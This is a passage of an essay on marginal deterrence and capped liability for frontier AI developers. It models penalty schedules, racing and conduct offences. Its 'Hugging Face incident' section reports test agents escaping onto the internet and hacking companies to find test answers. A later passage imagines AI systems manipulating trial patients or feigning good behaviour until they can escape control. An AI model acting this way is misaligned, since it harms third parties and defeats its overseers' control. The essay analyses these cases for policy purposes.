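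They then tested Mookherjee and Png's predictions about how the best schedule depends on the maximum penalty and the cost of catching offenders. In states with the death penalty, sentences for the same type of crime were at least 19 per cent longer, or about 2.4 years for the average inmate. Sentences were also longer where police wages, their measure of the cost of catching offenders, were lower. A typical difference in wages between states was associated with a difference of about one year in sentence length. Both patterns were stronger for more serious crimes, as the model predicts.

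Legislators and judges may therefore behave roughly as the theory recommends, though they might do so for other reasons. Voters who favour harsh punishment could support both the death penalty and long sentences without considering whether a robber might kill a witness. Crinò and colleagues don't claim that one policy causes the other. The survey also overrepresents long sentences, because most people who had served short ones for crimes in the 1970s or 1980s were no longer in prison in 2004.

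In the abstract of their 2017 working paper, Crinò and colleagues reported that steeper sanctions were associated with less severe crimes, "consistent with marginal deterrence being effective". They omitted this claim from the abstract they published in 2019, reporting only that sentences rise faster with severity in states with higher maximum penalties and cheaper detection.

The published paper's introduction still includes a simpler comparison. States with high crime in the late 1990s later punished the worst crimes more harshly and the mildest more leniently than other states did, and their violent crime fell more. Marginal deterrence could explain this, but states with unusually high crime in one period tend to move back towards the average in the next, whatever their courts do. Courts may also have become tougher on the worst crimes because there were fewer of them to punish.

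### Drivers who flee after a crash

A drunk driver who has just hit someone can wait for the police or drive away. Suppose a driver who stays will certainly serve a year for drunk driving. The police find half of those who flee, but by then the alcohol has left their blood, so they serve only six months for leaving the scene. The expected sentence is 12 months for staying and 3 for fleeing. If the legislature doubles the penalty for drunk driving, fleeing reduces the expected sentence by 21 months instead of 9. The tougher law discourages drunk driving but encourages drivers who hit someone to leave the victim.

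The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) estimates that drivers fled from more than 900,000 crashes reported to the American police in 2023, or 15 per cent of the total. These crashes killed 2,872 people.

French and Gumus studied what happened when American states lowered the legal alcohol limit for drivers to 0.08 per cent, which exposed more drivers to drunk-driving penalties. Using yearly state data from 1990 to 2010, they found that the lower limit increased hit-and-run deaths by 13 to 16 per cent. Other traffic deaths showed no similar increase, which makes it less likely that the roads had become more dangerous in general.

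The state figures don't show why a driver fled or whether the driver was drunk. Florida Atlantic University's *Study: Stricter BAC Limits May Lead to More Hit-and-Run Fatalities* reports that the researchers suspected drivers were fleeing to avoid drunk-driving penalties, which are often heavier than those for a sober hit-and-run, but could not confirm it. French recommended heavier penalties for hit-and-run. Legislators can do this without reducing the penalties for drunk driving, because the penalty for fleeing is still well below the heaviest available penalty.

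An older study from Ohio measured both effects of a tougher law. Time's *Drunk Driving* reported that researchers at Purdue University analysed 500,000 accidents from January 1982 to June 1983, when Ohio made drunk drivers more likely to go to jail and lose their licences. Alcohol-related accidents fell by 20 per cent, while hit-and-runs by drunk drivers rose by 8 per cent. If there had been 1,000 alcohol-related accidents before the law and drivers had fled from 100 of them, there would have been 800 afterwards, with drivers fleeing from 108. The law would have been worth having, but the share of accidents from which drivers fled would have risen from 10 to 13.5 per cent. The study covered only eighteen months in one state, and the police can only guess whether a driver who escaped was drunk. Even so, whether to flee after a crash is the kind of choice that marginal deterrence concerns,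 and both studies found the response it predicts.

### Certainty and severity

Later research supports Becker's view that offenders react more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the penalty. *Criminal Deterrence and Sentence Severity*, a research review, found that crime is consistently lower where conviction is more likely, and that the association with longer sentences is considerably weaker. These correlations may partly arise because people are harder to convict where crime is already high.

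Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, tried to isolate the effect of a longer sentence. They compared Californians who had two strikes with people who had also faced two serious charges but were convicted of a lesser offence on one of them. The first group could expect about four times as long in prison for their next felony, and the police arrested them about 15 per cent less often. This implies that sentences 10 per cent longer reduce crime by a little over 1 per cent. Open Philanthropy also uses an estimate that 10 per cent more policing reduces crime by about 3.5 per cent, although some of that reduction comes from taking offenders off the streets.

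Even the small estimated effect of longer sentences may be overstated. When Open Philanthropy reanalysed the data, it found that nearly all the difference was in drug arrests. Arrests for major crimes such as robbery and burglary fell by only 0.3 per cent. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, concludes from the best studies that the threat of more prison has "not much" deterrent effect.

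A personal threat may be more effective. In 2006 Italy released about 22,000 prisoners early and told them that if they committed another serious crime within five years, they would also have to serve the rest of the old sentence, so each knew exactly what they stood to lose. Each extra month left on the old sentence reduced a person's chance of returning to prison within seven months by 0.16 percentage points, from an average of about 11.5 per cent. But those with more time left had also spent less time in prison, which could have affected their behaviour too, so Open Philanthropy attributes only part of the result to deterrence with any confidence.

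Drivers respond to how likely they think punishment is, and they can learn that the chance is low. When Britain introduced a legal alcohol limit in 1967, deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell sharply, then largely recovered within a few years. Ross, who studied the law, thought publicity had led drivers to overestimate the risk of a breath test. In 1970 the police gave only one test for every 2 million miles driven. Finland raised its maximum sentence for drunk driving from two years to four in 1950, with no obvious effect on accidents. Ross also warned, as Becker had, that courts may avoid imposing penalties they think are too harsh.

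Randomized trials provide the clearest evidence on the certainty of punishment. In New Jersey, researchers studied 198 people on probation who could afford their court-ordered payments but had not kept up with them. Of those sent a formal notice threatening jail, 39 per cent eventually paid in full, compared with 13 per cent of those who received the usual treatment. In Hawaii, a judge began briefly jailing probationers immediately after each failed drug test. Within a year, 21 per cent of those assigned to the programme had been arrested for a new crime, compared with 47 per cent of the others.

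The Hawaiian programme was much less effective elsewhere. In four mainland states, the share of people arrested fell only from 44 to 40 per cent, and in Delaware from 56 to 53 per cent, which could easily have been chance. Open Philanthropy points out that many of these people had few alternatives because of poverty, addiction or mental illness. The New Jersey group, by contrast, could pay. A drug test also detects an offence quickly and cheaply, which isn't possible with most crimes. Certainty seems to matter more than severity, but mainly for people who can comply and offences the authorities can detect.

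### From street crime to company executives

Studies of Texas drillers and polluting subsidiaries show that companies respond to how much they could lose. The studies don't test whether companies respond to the difference between two penalties, because nobody in them was choosing between two risky business plans.

In some ways executives should respond more to differences between penalties than robbers do. Kovandzic and colleagues suggest that long sentences have little effect partly because many criminals don't know the law, don't expect the police to catch them, or are drunk or on drugs. An executive has lawyers who can explain the difference between a five-year offence and a twenty-year one before anyone makes a decision. Like the probationers who could afford to pay, executives also usually have a legal alternative.

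Lawyers can also help an executive avoid punishment. After California passed its three-strikes law, the share of cases that went to a jury rose by almost 10 per cent. Iyengar links the rise to defendants who had nothing left to gain from a plea bargain. Marvell and Moody expect offenders to spend more on avoiding conviction when penalties rise, and cite research on antitrust cases, where the defendants are businesses and their managers. An executive may be able to avoid creating evidence by cancelling a safety test, or by discussing its results only by phone. If a company does this more often for its most dangerous projects, the chance of conviction falls for the projects that carry the heaviest penalties.

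Offenders can also move to places with lighter penalties. Iyengar found that among Californians facing a third strike who committed another crime, the chance of committing it in another state rose by 8.5 percentage points. A company with offices in several countries can transfer a project between them more easily than an individual offender can move to another state.

A robber decides alone and serves the sentence personally, whereas in a company an engineer may understand the danger, a product manager may choose the schedule, and a chief executive may approve a summary that omits the danger. A heavier penalty for the more harmful plan changes the decision only if the person who could go to prison knows which plan is more harmful, and it may give a chief executive who doesn't know a reason not to ask.

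Executives are also rarely prosecuted for dangerous decisions. If the chance of conviction is 1 in 50, raising the sentence from 5 years to 20 adds less than four months to the expected time in prison, even before discounting. A bonus or the fear of losing to a competitor could easily outweigh that. Executives would eventually learn how small the chance is, as the British drivers did, and probably faster, because their lawyers track such cases.

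The deterrent effect of a penalty that applies only after a disaster also depends on how likely the executive thinks the disaster is. Suppose the executive thinks a plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and that conviction would then be certain and would add 20 years to the sentence. The expected addition is about a week in prison. If the executive thinks the chance is 1 in a million, the expected addition is about ten minutes.

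## How capped penalties bear on a developer choosing between risks

A robber who shoots a witness knows what the shot will do, but a developer that releases a risky AI model doesn't know whether the release will harm anyone, and most likely it won't. To apply to developers, the model of marginal deterrence must therefore include the probability q that a plan causes a harm of size H.

The expected harm to society is qH. A company worth W can't pay more than W, so even if a court is certain to hold it liable, its expected liability is only

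q × min(H, W),

where min(H, W) is the smaller of the two amounts. If plan 1 is the safer plan and plan 2 the more dangerous one, with profits G1 and G2, the company has no reason to prefer plan 2 as long as

q2 × min(H2, W) − q1 × min(H1, W) ≥ G2 − G1.

### Three projects for a $500 billion company

Suppose a developer worth $500 billion can pursue one of three projects. Project A is a sales assistant with a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, mostly by helping fraudsters. Project B is a system that does scientific research with little supervision and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. Project C is the same research system with a switch that can shut down every running copy. The switch limits the harm to $1 trillion but doesn't make an accident less likely.

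| Project | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| C | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| B | 1% | $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion |

Choosing B over A benefits the company if B brings more than $4.9 billion in extra profit, but it benefits society only if the extra profit exceeds $99.9 billion. Switching from C to B prevents $90 billion of expected harm but does not reduce the company's liability.

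Liability still gives the company some reason to make the disaster less likely. Cutting B's risk from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent would save the company $2.5 billion in expected damages and prevent $50 billion of expected harm. The company's expected liability covers all of the expected harm in project A, half in project C and 5 per cent in project B. This share falls as the potential disaster gets larger. A plan with a 20 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of harm has the same expected harm as B, but its expected liability is $100 billion, twenty times as much.

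The numbers, though invented, are in realistic proportion. *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes an example from the policy analyst Dean Ball in which someone uses an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, while the company is worth only $800 billion.

### Adding a prison sentence

Suppose the chief executive goes to prison for 20 years if a project does $1 billion of harm or more. The expected sentence is two years for project A and 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, for each of projects B and C. Switching from the sales assistant to the research system cuts the executive's expected sentence by 90 per cent but raises the expected harm a thousandfold.

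A flat penalty is neutral between a lesser and a greater crime when the offender knows what each will do. When the outcome is uncertain, a flat penalty based on harm favours a rare, vast risk over a frequent, modest one, because every accident above the threshold brings the same sentence and the expected sentence depends only on how often accidents happen.

The prison sentence can even undo some of the good that liability does. Suppose the executive owns 1 per cent of the company. Project B costs the company $4.9 billion more than A in expected damages, of which the executive bears $49 million. Project A exposes the executive to 1.8 more expected years in prison than B. If the executive would pay more than about $27 million to avoid a year in prison, B is the better choice for the executive even if it brings no extra profit. Someone whose shares are worth $5 billion might well pay that.

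A company that runs both projects faces a similar distortion when it decides where to spend its safety budget. Suppose it can afford to halve either A's risk or B's. Halving A's risk cuts the expected sentence by a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, while halving B's cuts the sentence by only five weeks but prevents $50 billion of expected harm.

Longer sentences can't correct this. The law would have to impose 200 years for the larger disaster to give B the same expected sentence as A. If 20 years is the maximum, the law would have to cut the sentence for A's accident to two years. Making the expected sentences proportional to the expected harms would mean cutting it to about 18 hours, for an accident that does a billion dollars of damage. The legislature could instead raise the threshold to $1 trillion. That would remove the reason to prefer B, but it would also remove the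 prison penalty for A. Neither change would distinguish B from C.

### The developer's own life

People who run AI companies could die in a catastrophe too, but each of them can lose only one life. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, at the usual American valuation of a life. A project with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone therefore imposes an expected loss of about $100,000 on its chief executive and $800 trillion on the world's eight billion people.

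A rich founder may value survival far more than that. Suppose a founder who owns a tenth of the company values their life, including the use of their fortune, at $100 billion. The 1 per cent chance of extinction is then as bad for the founder as losing $1 billion, and $10 billion of extra profit for the company would offset it, since the founder's share would be $1 billion.

An executive's personal risk from a disaster that most people survive is tiny. If all of project B's harm consisted of deaths at $10 million each, it would kill a million people, or one in 8,000. An executive who was no more exposed than anyone else would have a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying from it. Avoiding that risk is worth $12.50 if the executive's life is valued at $10 million, and $125,000 if it is valued at $100 billion.

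Unlike the law, the executive's own risk of dying adds some marginal deterrence above the point where the company goes bankrupt, because that risk keeps rising until the disaster kills everyone. But it adds very little for each extra death. Executives who care about their families or about strangers have more reason to hold back, but how much more depends on the person.

Developers might also expect AI to save their lives. In slides from a lecture, Jones (2025) estimated the one-time risk of extinction that people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. If each doubling of income always adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should accept a 33 per cent risk. If the satisfaction from extra income falls faster than that, they should accept 2 per cent or less, because people who are already comfortable gain more from living longer than from buying another television. But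 if AI would also halve death rates, even these more cautious people should accept a risk of about 25 per cent. Jones wondered whether entrepreneurs might be among the less cautious.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and found that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting if only the interests of people now alive are considered. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) found that a planner who weighed the welfare of society as a whole would tolerate an immediate, one-off extinction risk only below 0.28 per cent.

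These models make different assumptions about growth and health, so the gap between 0.28 and 33 per cent doesn't measure how much more reckless a selfish developer would be. The models do show that fear of death alone doesn't guarantee caution. A founder in late middle age with a serious illness could rationally accept much worse odds of survival than a 20-year-old could.

### Developers who think the risk is tiny

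Penalties for a disaster deter a developer even less if it thinks the disaster is unlikely. Suppose the company thinks project B has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong instead of 1 in 100. It then expects to pay $5 million in damages instead of $5 billion. Its expected liability for project A is still $100 million, because accidents there are common enough for the company to know the true odds. If the company puts B's risk below 1 in 5,000, it expects less liability from B than from A, and would choose B even for slightly less profit.

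Mistakes of this kind are more likely with rare disasters. Trout reviews research showing that people often round very small probabilities down to zero, though they sometimes exaggerate them. Companies in older industries, which have seen catastrophes happen, tend to manage such risks better than those in newer industries. Frontier AI has many venture-backed start-ups, whose founders are generally optimistic.

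*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5 per cent, and a tenth of them put it at 25 per cent or more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the risk of catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent. When estimates differ this much, the developer most willing to go ahead with a dangerous project is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, so a penalty that would stop the average developer may not stop that one.

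Developers' different beliefs about risk also make it impossible to set one correct penalty. Suppose two developers each have a 10 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, but one knows this and the other thinks the chance is 1 per cent. Damages of $1 billion give the first developer the right incentive. The second needs to face $10 billion, which would make the first far too cautious. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, showed that taxes meant to make developers bear the social cost of AI fail because a regulator can't observe what each developer believes. They also named limited liability as an obstacle in an earlier version of the paper. Project B faces both obstacles. To correct a developer that underestimates the risk a thousandfold, a court would have to multiply damages that the company already can't pay.

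Their alternative is for the regulator to decide whether a system needs a restricted trial first, and then to allow or refuse its release based on the results. The effect of a penalty for taking the risk, whether or not harm follows, would also depend less on what the developer believes about the disaster.

### Rivals who might go first

A developer's beliefs about its competitors can cancel the deterrent effect of its own exposure to harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals racing to deploy an AI system that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The winner takes the prize, but both suffer the same loss if the system is misaligned.

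Suppose two companies, each worth $500 billion, are competing for a prize worth $50 billion. Deploying costs $20 billion and carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out both companies. The company that deploys first expects $45 billion from the prize, minus $50 billion from the possible disaster and $20 billion in costs, for a net loss of $25 billion. If it waits while its rival deploys, it wins nothing and still expects to lose $50 billion. Each company would therefore rather deploy first than let its rival do so, though both would be better off if neither deployed.

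A worse disaster doesn't deter either side from going first. If each side stood to lose $5 trillion, going first would mean an expected loss of $475 billion and waiting an expected loss of $500 billion. Going first is still better by $25 billion because the expected loss from the disaster is the same either way. Tan calls the conditions in which rivals deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

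Legal liability does not help in this example. A company that caused the disaster would owe damages, but it would already have lost everything, as it would have if its rival had caused the disaster. Damages deter a company from going first only if they take something it would have kept by waiting. If the disaster had spared the rival, neither company would have lost anything by waiting, and both would have held back. In this race, liability therefore works best against disasters that ruin only the company responsible, and it stops working when they are large enough to ruin its competitors too.

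Developers who think their own systems are safer than their rivals' have a further reason to hurry. If a company thinks its own system has a 10 per cent chance of disaster and its rival's has 15 per cent, waiting means an expected loss of $75 billion, and the advantage of going first doubles to $50 billion. With $5 trillion at stake for each side, the advantage rises to $275 billion, so fear of the disaster speeds up the race. Tan predicts that a smaller AI accident would not slow the race either, unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

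The result depends on the strong assumption that the rival will certainly deploy if the company waits. If the chance were only 40 per cent, waiting would cost the company $20 billion on average, less than the $25 billion from going first, so it would wait. The size of the disaster would also matter again. With $500 billion at stake for each side, the company waits if it thinks the chance of its rival deploying is below 50 per cent. With $5 trillion at stake, it waits if it thinks the chance is below 95 per cent. Tan cites a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that rivals can sustain mutual restraint when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. That study covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan considers a race already under way.

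Some developers describe their position as Tan does. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, who admitted he had been slow to work on AI and humanoid robots because he feared making *Terminator* real. He concluded that it was happening anyway and that "you can either be a spectator or a participant".

Tan suggests making developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. In the example, a guaranteed loss of just over $25 billion would make waiting the better choice. Sharing the prize would also work. If the winner had to give half of it to the loser, going first would be $20 billion worse than waiting.

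### Reputation and the market

Customers punish careless companies without a court's help, but mostly for the kind of accident that project A might cause. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such errors lose an agency money and damage its reputation, so it pays for safety training, and competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on it than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because it doesn't collect the full value of a safer model. Tsoy considers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

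Reputation adds little to the penalty for a catastrophe, because bankruptcy already takes everything the company has, including its future profits. Suppose that any accident of $1 billion or more would cost a surviving developer $20 billion in lost business. Project A's expected cost rises from $0.1 billion to $2.1 billion, while Project B's stays at $5 billion because a disaster would bankrupt the company anyway. The extra profit B needs to beat A therefore falls from $4.9 billion to $2.9 billion. Like the flat prison sentence, the threat of reputational damage pushes the company away from frequent accidents and towards rare ones.

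The victims of a catastrophe may not be customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to prevent harms that fall on third parties, arrive late or are hard to trace. It also notes that a company that invests heavily in reducing risks may fall behind one that puts speed first. Trout adds that fixing common errors makes a product easier to sell, but preventing a disaster that will probably never happen gives no reliable advantage over competitors.

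Falling behind can destroy a company just as a lawsuit can. For a start-up losing billions of dollars a year, the more obvious danger is that investors will give up on it. If project B raised the $500 billion company's chance of surviving the next few years by one percentage point, that would be worth $5 billion to its owners, more than the $4.9 billion difference in expected liability. This supports Trout's view that competition distorts these companies' decisions at least as much as the limit on what they can pay. But the two distortions reinforce each other. If the company had to bear the full expected harm, B would have to raise its chance of survival by 20 points, instead of about one, to be worth choosing.

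### Safeguards that reduce both risks

A developer doesn't have to choose between reducing a modest risk and reducing a vast one if the same precaution reduces both. A research system like B would probably cause ordinary accidents as well, so suppose it also has a 10 per cent chance of doing $1 billion of harm, and that a testing programme costing $40 million would halve both risks. The programme would save the company $50 million in expected damages for ordinary accidents and shorten the chief executive's expected sentence by a year. The company would buy it even if it never thought about the $10 trillion disaster, and doing so would also prevent $50 billion of expected harm from that disaster.

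Trout and Tan both expect some overlap between the causes of smaller and larger disasters. Trout argues that if smaller catastrophes and human extinction have related causes, reducing one should reduce the other. In Tan's account, the same misalignment could cause either, and a developer can't tell in advance which. Where the causes do overlap, penalties for modest accidents provide much of the deterrence that penalties for catastrophes can't.

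The overlap is weakest for the systems that would be hardest to control. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. The patients sue, and the developer fixes or shuts down the system. A system that understood its situation better might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Training that removes clumsy deception might not stop a system from waiting like this, but the company's accident record would improve either way. Preventing both kinds of deception may take new safety research, which markets tend to underfund because every competitor can use the results, as Weil (2024) points out in *The limits of liability*.

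A safeguard can also encourage a developer to take on a project it would otherwise have avoided. According to *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a developer refuses to release any system with more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a new technique cuts one system's risk from 16 to 8 per cent, the developer releases it, and the public's risk from that system rises from zero to 8 per cent.

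### Choices that change only the worst outcome

Capped penalties distort some safety decisions more than others. The table shows four ways the $500 billion company could become less careful, with the 20-year sentence in place.

| The company allows | Extra expected harm | Extra expected liability | Extra expected prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of a $1 billion accident to rise from 10% to 20% | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | 2 years |
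| An accident with a 10% chance to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion | $9.9 billion | $9.9 billion | None |
| The chance of a $10 trillion disaster to rise from 1% to 2% | $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.2 years |
| A disaster with a 1% chance to grow from $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $90 billion | None | None |

Liability works as it should in the first two rows, because the company can pay for the whole accident. In the third row it is much too weak, but it still gives the company some reason to be careful. The last row is the only one where the company and its chief executive lose nothing by being less careful.

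The problem is therefore most serious when a developer's options differ mainly in their worst outcomes. Examples include deciding how many copies of a system to run at once, whether to let it operate power grids as well as write reports, and whether to publish the model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), which nobody can recall afterwards. Each of these decisions may also affect the chance of an accident, and to that extent the developer has some reason to be careful. But if the accident would bankrupt the developer anyway, it has no legal reason to care whether the result is a national disaster or a global one.

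## Punishing graded risk-taking before harm occurs

A court can punish a company for running an AI system without a shutdown switch, even if no one has died as a result. The chance of punishment then depends on the chance that inspectors notice the missing switch, which may be far higher than the chance of a disaster.

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, who takes action and when. The state can intervene before an act, as when it fences off a reservoir to prevent pollution. It can also punish the act, or wait and punish the harm. A speeding ticket is a sanction for an act, as is the penalty for a conduct offence, while damages after a crash are a sanction for harm.

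Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, considers an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of doing 1,000 of harm. If the state punishes only the harm, it can deter only people with at least 500 to lose, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 500 is an expected loss of 50. If the state always punishes the act, it can deter anyone with at least 50 to lose.

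More generally, let G be the benefit of the act, q the chance that it causes harm and p the chance that the state catches and punishes it. To deter the act, a sanction for harm must be at least G/q, even if conviction is certain once harm occurs, and a sanction for the act itself must be at least G/p. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and inspectors catch one offender in twenty, the penalty for the act can be one-fiftieth of the penalty for the harm. But if an activity causes harm 30 per cent of the time and inspectors catch 10 per cent of the people who engage in it, the same penalty deters more when it is imposed for the harm.

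Polinsky and Shavell add that some acts are easier to observe than their results. An inspector may find it easier to check an oil tanker's tanks than to work out which ship caused a leak. But police can more easily catch drivers who crash than drivers who merely speed. The state may also struggle to estimate the expected harm from an act, whereas it can measure the damage after an accident. For AI, estimating expected harm is the most serious of these difficulties.

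### Sentences for the three projects

The developer in the previous section could build a sales assistant that might help fraudsters (project A), a research system without a shutdown switch (B) or the same system with one (C). A law that imposed 20 years in prison for any accident costing $1 billion or more gave the chief executive a longer expected sentence for A than for B or C.

Suppose the law instead makes each project an offence in itself, with sentences of 2, 8 and 20 years. The chief executive has a 40 per cent chance of being detected, and detection always leads to conviction.

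| Project | Expected harm | Sentence for the act | Expected sentence for the act | Expected sentence under the accident law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.1 billion | 2 years | 0.8 years | 2 years |
| C | $10 billion | 8 years | 3.2 years | 0.2 years |
| B | $100 billion | 20 years | 8 years | 0.2 years |

The most dangerous project now carries the longest expected sentence. Leaving out the switch adds 4.8 years, whereas under the accident law it added nothing. Most of the improvement comes from the higher chance of punishment. At these odds, six months in prison for running project B would deter as much as 20 years after a disaster.

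When adding the new offences, the legislature would also have to reduce the sentence for the smaller accident. If it kept the 20-year sentence for accidents, and nobody could serve more than 20 years in total, the expected sentences would be about 2.7 years for A, 3.4 for C and 8.1 for B. The gap between A and C would shrink from 2.4 years to eight months.

Besides ranking the projects, fines can make the company bear the full expected harm if the fine for each act equals that harm divided by the chance of detection. The fines would be $250 million for A, $25 billion for C and $250 billion for B, all of which a company worth $500 billion could pay. Under ordinary liability, the company expected to pay $5 billion whether it chose C or B.

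These fines stop rising once the expected harm exceeds 40 per cent of the company's value, or $200 billion. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction, valued as before at $10 million a life, is an expected harm of $800 trillion, four thousand times that limit. A court also seems very unlikely to take half of a company's value for a project that has hurt nobody.

### How many grades fit

A 20-year maximum sentence allows only a few grades of punishment. Suppose each step up in risk brings the executive an advantage worth two years of liberty. To deter each step, the expected sentence must rise by at least two years. With a 40 per cent chance of detection, the sentences themselves must be at least 2/0.4 = 5 years apart, so the law can have at most four grades, at 5, 10, 15 and 20 years.

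If S is the longest sentence and g is the value of each step in years, the number of grades is at most

pS/g,

rounded down. Doubling the chance of detection to 80 per cent makes room for eight grades. At 10 per cent there is room for one, and at 5 per cent for none. Once the sentence has reached its maximum, the state can add grades only by inspecting more.

The table's sentences of 2, 8 and 20 years are unevenly spaced and produce a different result. The expected sentence for A is only 0.8 years, so an executive whose gain from A is worth two years in prison will still run it. The next two steps add 2.4 and 4.8 expected years, which is enough to keep the executive from moving up to C or B. The schedule therefore achieves marginal deterrence but gives up absolute deterrence for A.

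Discounting reduces the number of possible grades further. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the first grade needs a sentence of about 6 years and the second about 14. A third would need 28 years, so only two fit under the 20-year maximum.

With so few steps, the sentences can rise with the risk but can't be proportional to the harm. The expected harm from B is ten times that from C and a thousand times that from A. If B carries 20 years, proportional sentences would be two years for C and about a week for A. The expected sentence for C would then exceed that for A by less than ten months, too little to outweigh an advantage worth two years. If a project with a 1 per cent chance of extinction were added and carried 20 years, the proportional sentence for B would fall to 22 hours.

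Marginal deterrence depends on the extra gain from the worse act, so four grades could be enough if developers do not gain much more from risking a global disaster than from risking a national one.

Only the top grade of risk should carry the longest sentence. *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* found that only the most harmful acts should carry the maximum when the same inspectors look for every kind of offence, as they would inside an AI company. For risks above the top grade, a regulator could still refuse permission for a project or stop it in advance. Shavell favours prevention when sanctions are too weak, and the length of the maximum sentence doesn't limit prevention.

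### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other company. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents were looking for answers to their assignment. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that outside investigators found about 700 agents took part in the attack.

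The damage was limited. Hugging Face didn't sue, and worked with OpenAI to repair its systems. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. A sanction proportional to the damage would have been trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

But the incident pointed to a much larger risk. Slabe notes that the same kind of agent could attack a hospital network or a power grid. Nobody knows the real figures, but as an invented example, suppose the break-in cost $5 million to repair and the same failure in a slightly different test had a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage would be $1 billion, or 200 times the harm that occurred. The actual damage may have been small only because the agents were after nothing but test answers.

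A conduct offence would apply to decisions people made before the agents got out, such as reducing safeguards or leaving a route to the internet. It could apply equally to a company that made the same decisions and was lucky. Slabe reports that when Anthropic checked its test records because of the Hugging Face breach, it found three earlier intrusions it hadn't noticed. An inspector might well have missed those intrusions too, but could have checked whether the test environment had an internet connection.

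Slabe argues that no existing crime clearly fits what happened. An AI system can't be a defendant, and American and English courts generally can't convict a company unless a person had a guilty mind. Slabe therefore proposes making a company guilty if its AI system caused harm above a set threshold, unless the company proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. This would remove the need for a guilty person. But because the offence depends on harm, it would miss a contained incident like this one unless the threshold were low, and a low threshold would also catch many ordinary accidents.

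### What could define a grade

Legislators could define the grades by what an AI system can do, for example whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network. These abilities are more closely tied to danger than the amount of computing used in training, but officials have to test for them. Legislators could also base the grades on what the developer did, such as skipping a required test, ignoring a warning or hiding a result.

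Shavell observed that safety regulators tend to concentrate on things they can easily judge and check. They require hotels to install sprinklers but don't usually regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in the basement. The shutdown switch that distinguishes projects C and B is like a sprinkler system, because an inspector can see whether it exists and ask for a demonstration. This is encouraging, since ordinary liability gave the developer no reason to install the switch.

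Using both the danger and the developer's fault quickly fills up the scale. The table shows one way to use the four sentences.

| What the system could do | Developer skipped a required test or safeguard | Developer went ahead despite a clear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Kill thousands of people | 5 years | 10 years |
| Kill millions of people | 15 years | 20 years |

In each column, moving from a risk to thousands of people to a risk to millions adds ten years, or four expected years. If the 10-year and 15-year sentences were swapped, that step would add only two expected years, and sentences would depend more on warnings than on the size of the disaster. A careless manager can get a longer sentence than a reckless one, and some people will object to this. They have a point about blame, but for marginal deterrence, steering managers away from the larger disaster matters more. There is no room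 left for a third level of danger, such as human extinction.

Written warnings are good evidence of fault because they show what a manager knew, but using them as evidence gives managers a reason to discourage staff from writing anything down. A law could counter this by requiring a written safety assessment before each major decision and making it an offence not to have one.

Concealment is harder to fit into the scale because it changes the odds of detection. Suppose hiding test results cuts the chance of detection from 40% to 20%. A manager who faces 10 years then reduces the expected sentence from four years to two by hiding them, and the law would have to double the sentence to 20 years to cancel that advantage. A manager who already faces the maximum of 20 years cuts the expected sentence by four years, and the law can't raise the sentence to offset this. The state therefore has to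 make concealment difficult, perhaps by having outside testers send their results directly to the regulator.

Intent doesn't need its own grade, because somebody who builds an AI system to kill people can already be guilty of attempted murder, even if nobody is hurt. Giving intent the top grade would reserve five years of the scale for a very rare kind of developer.

### Ranking risks that nobody can measure

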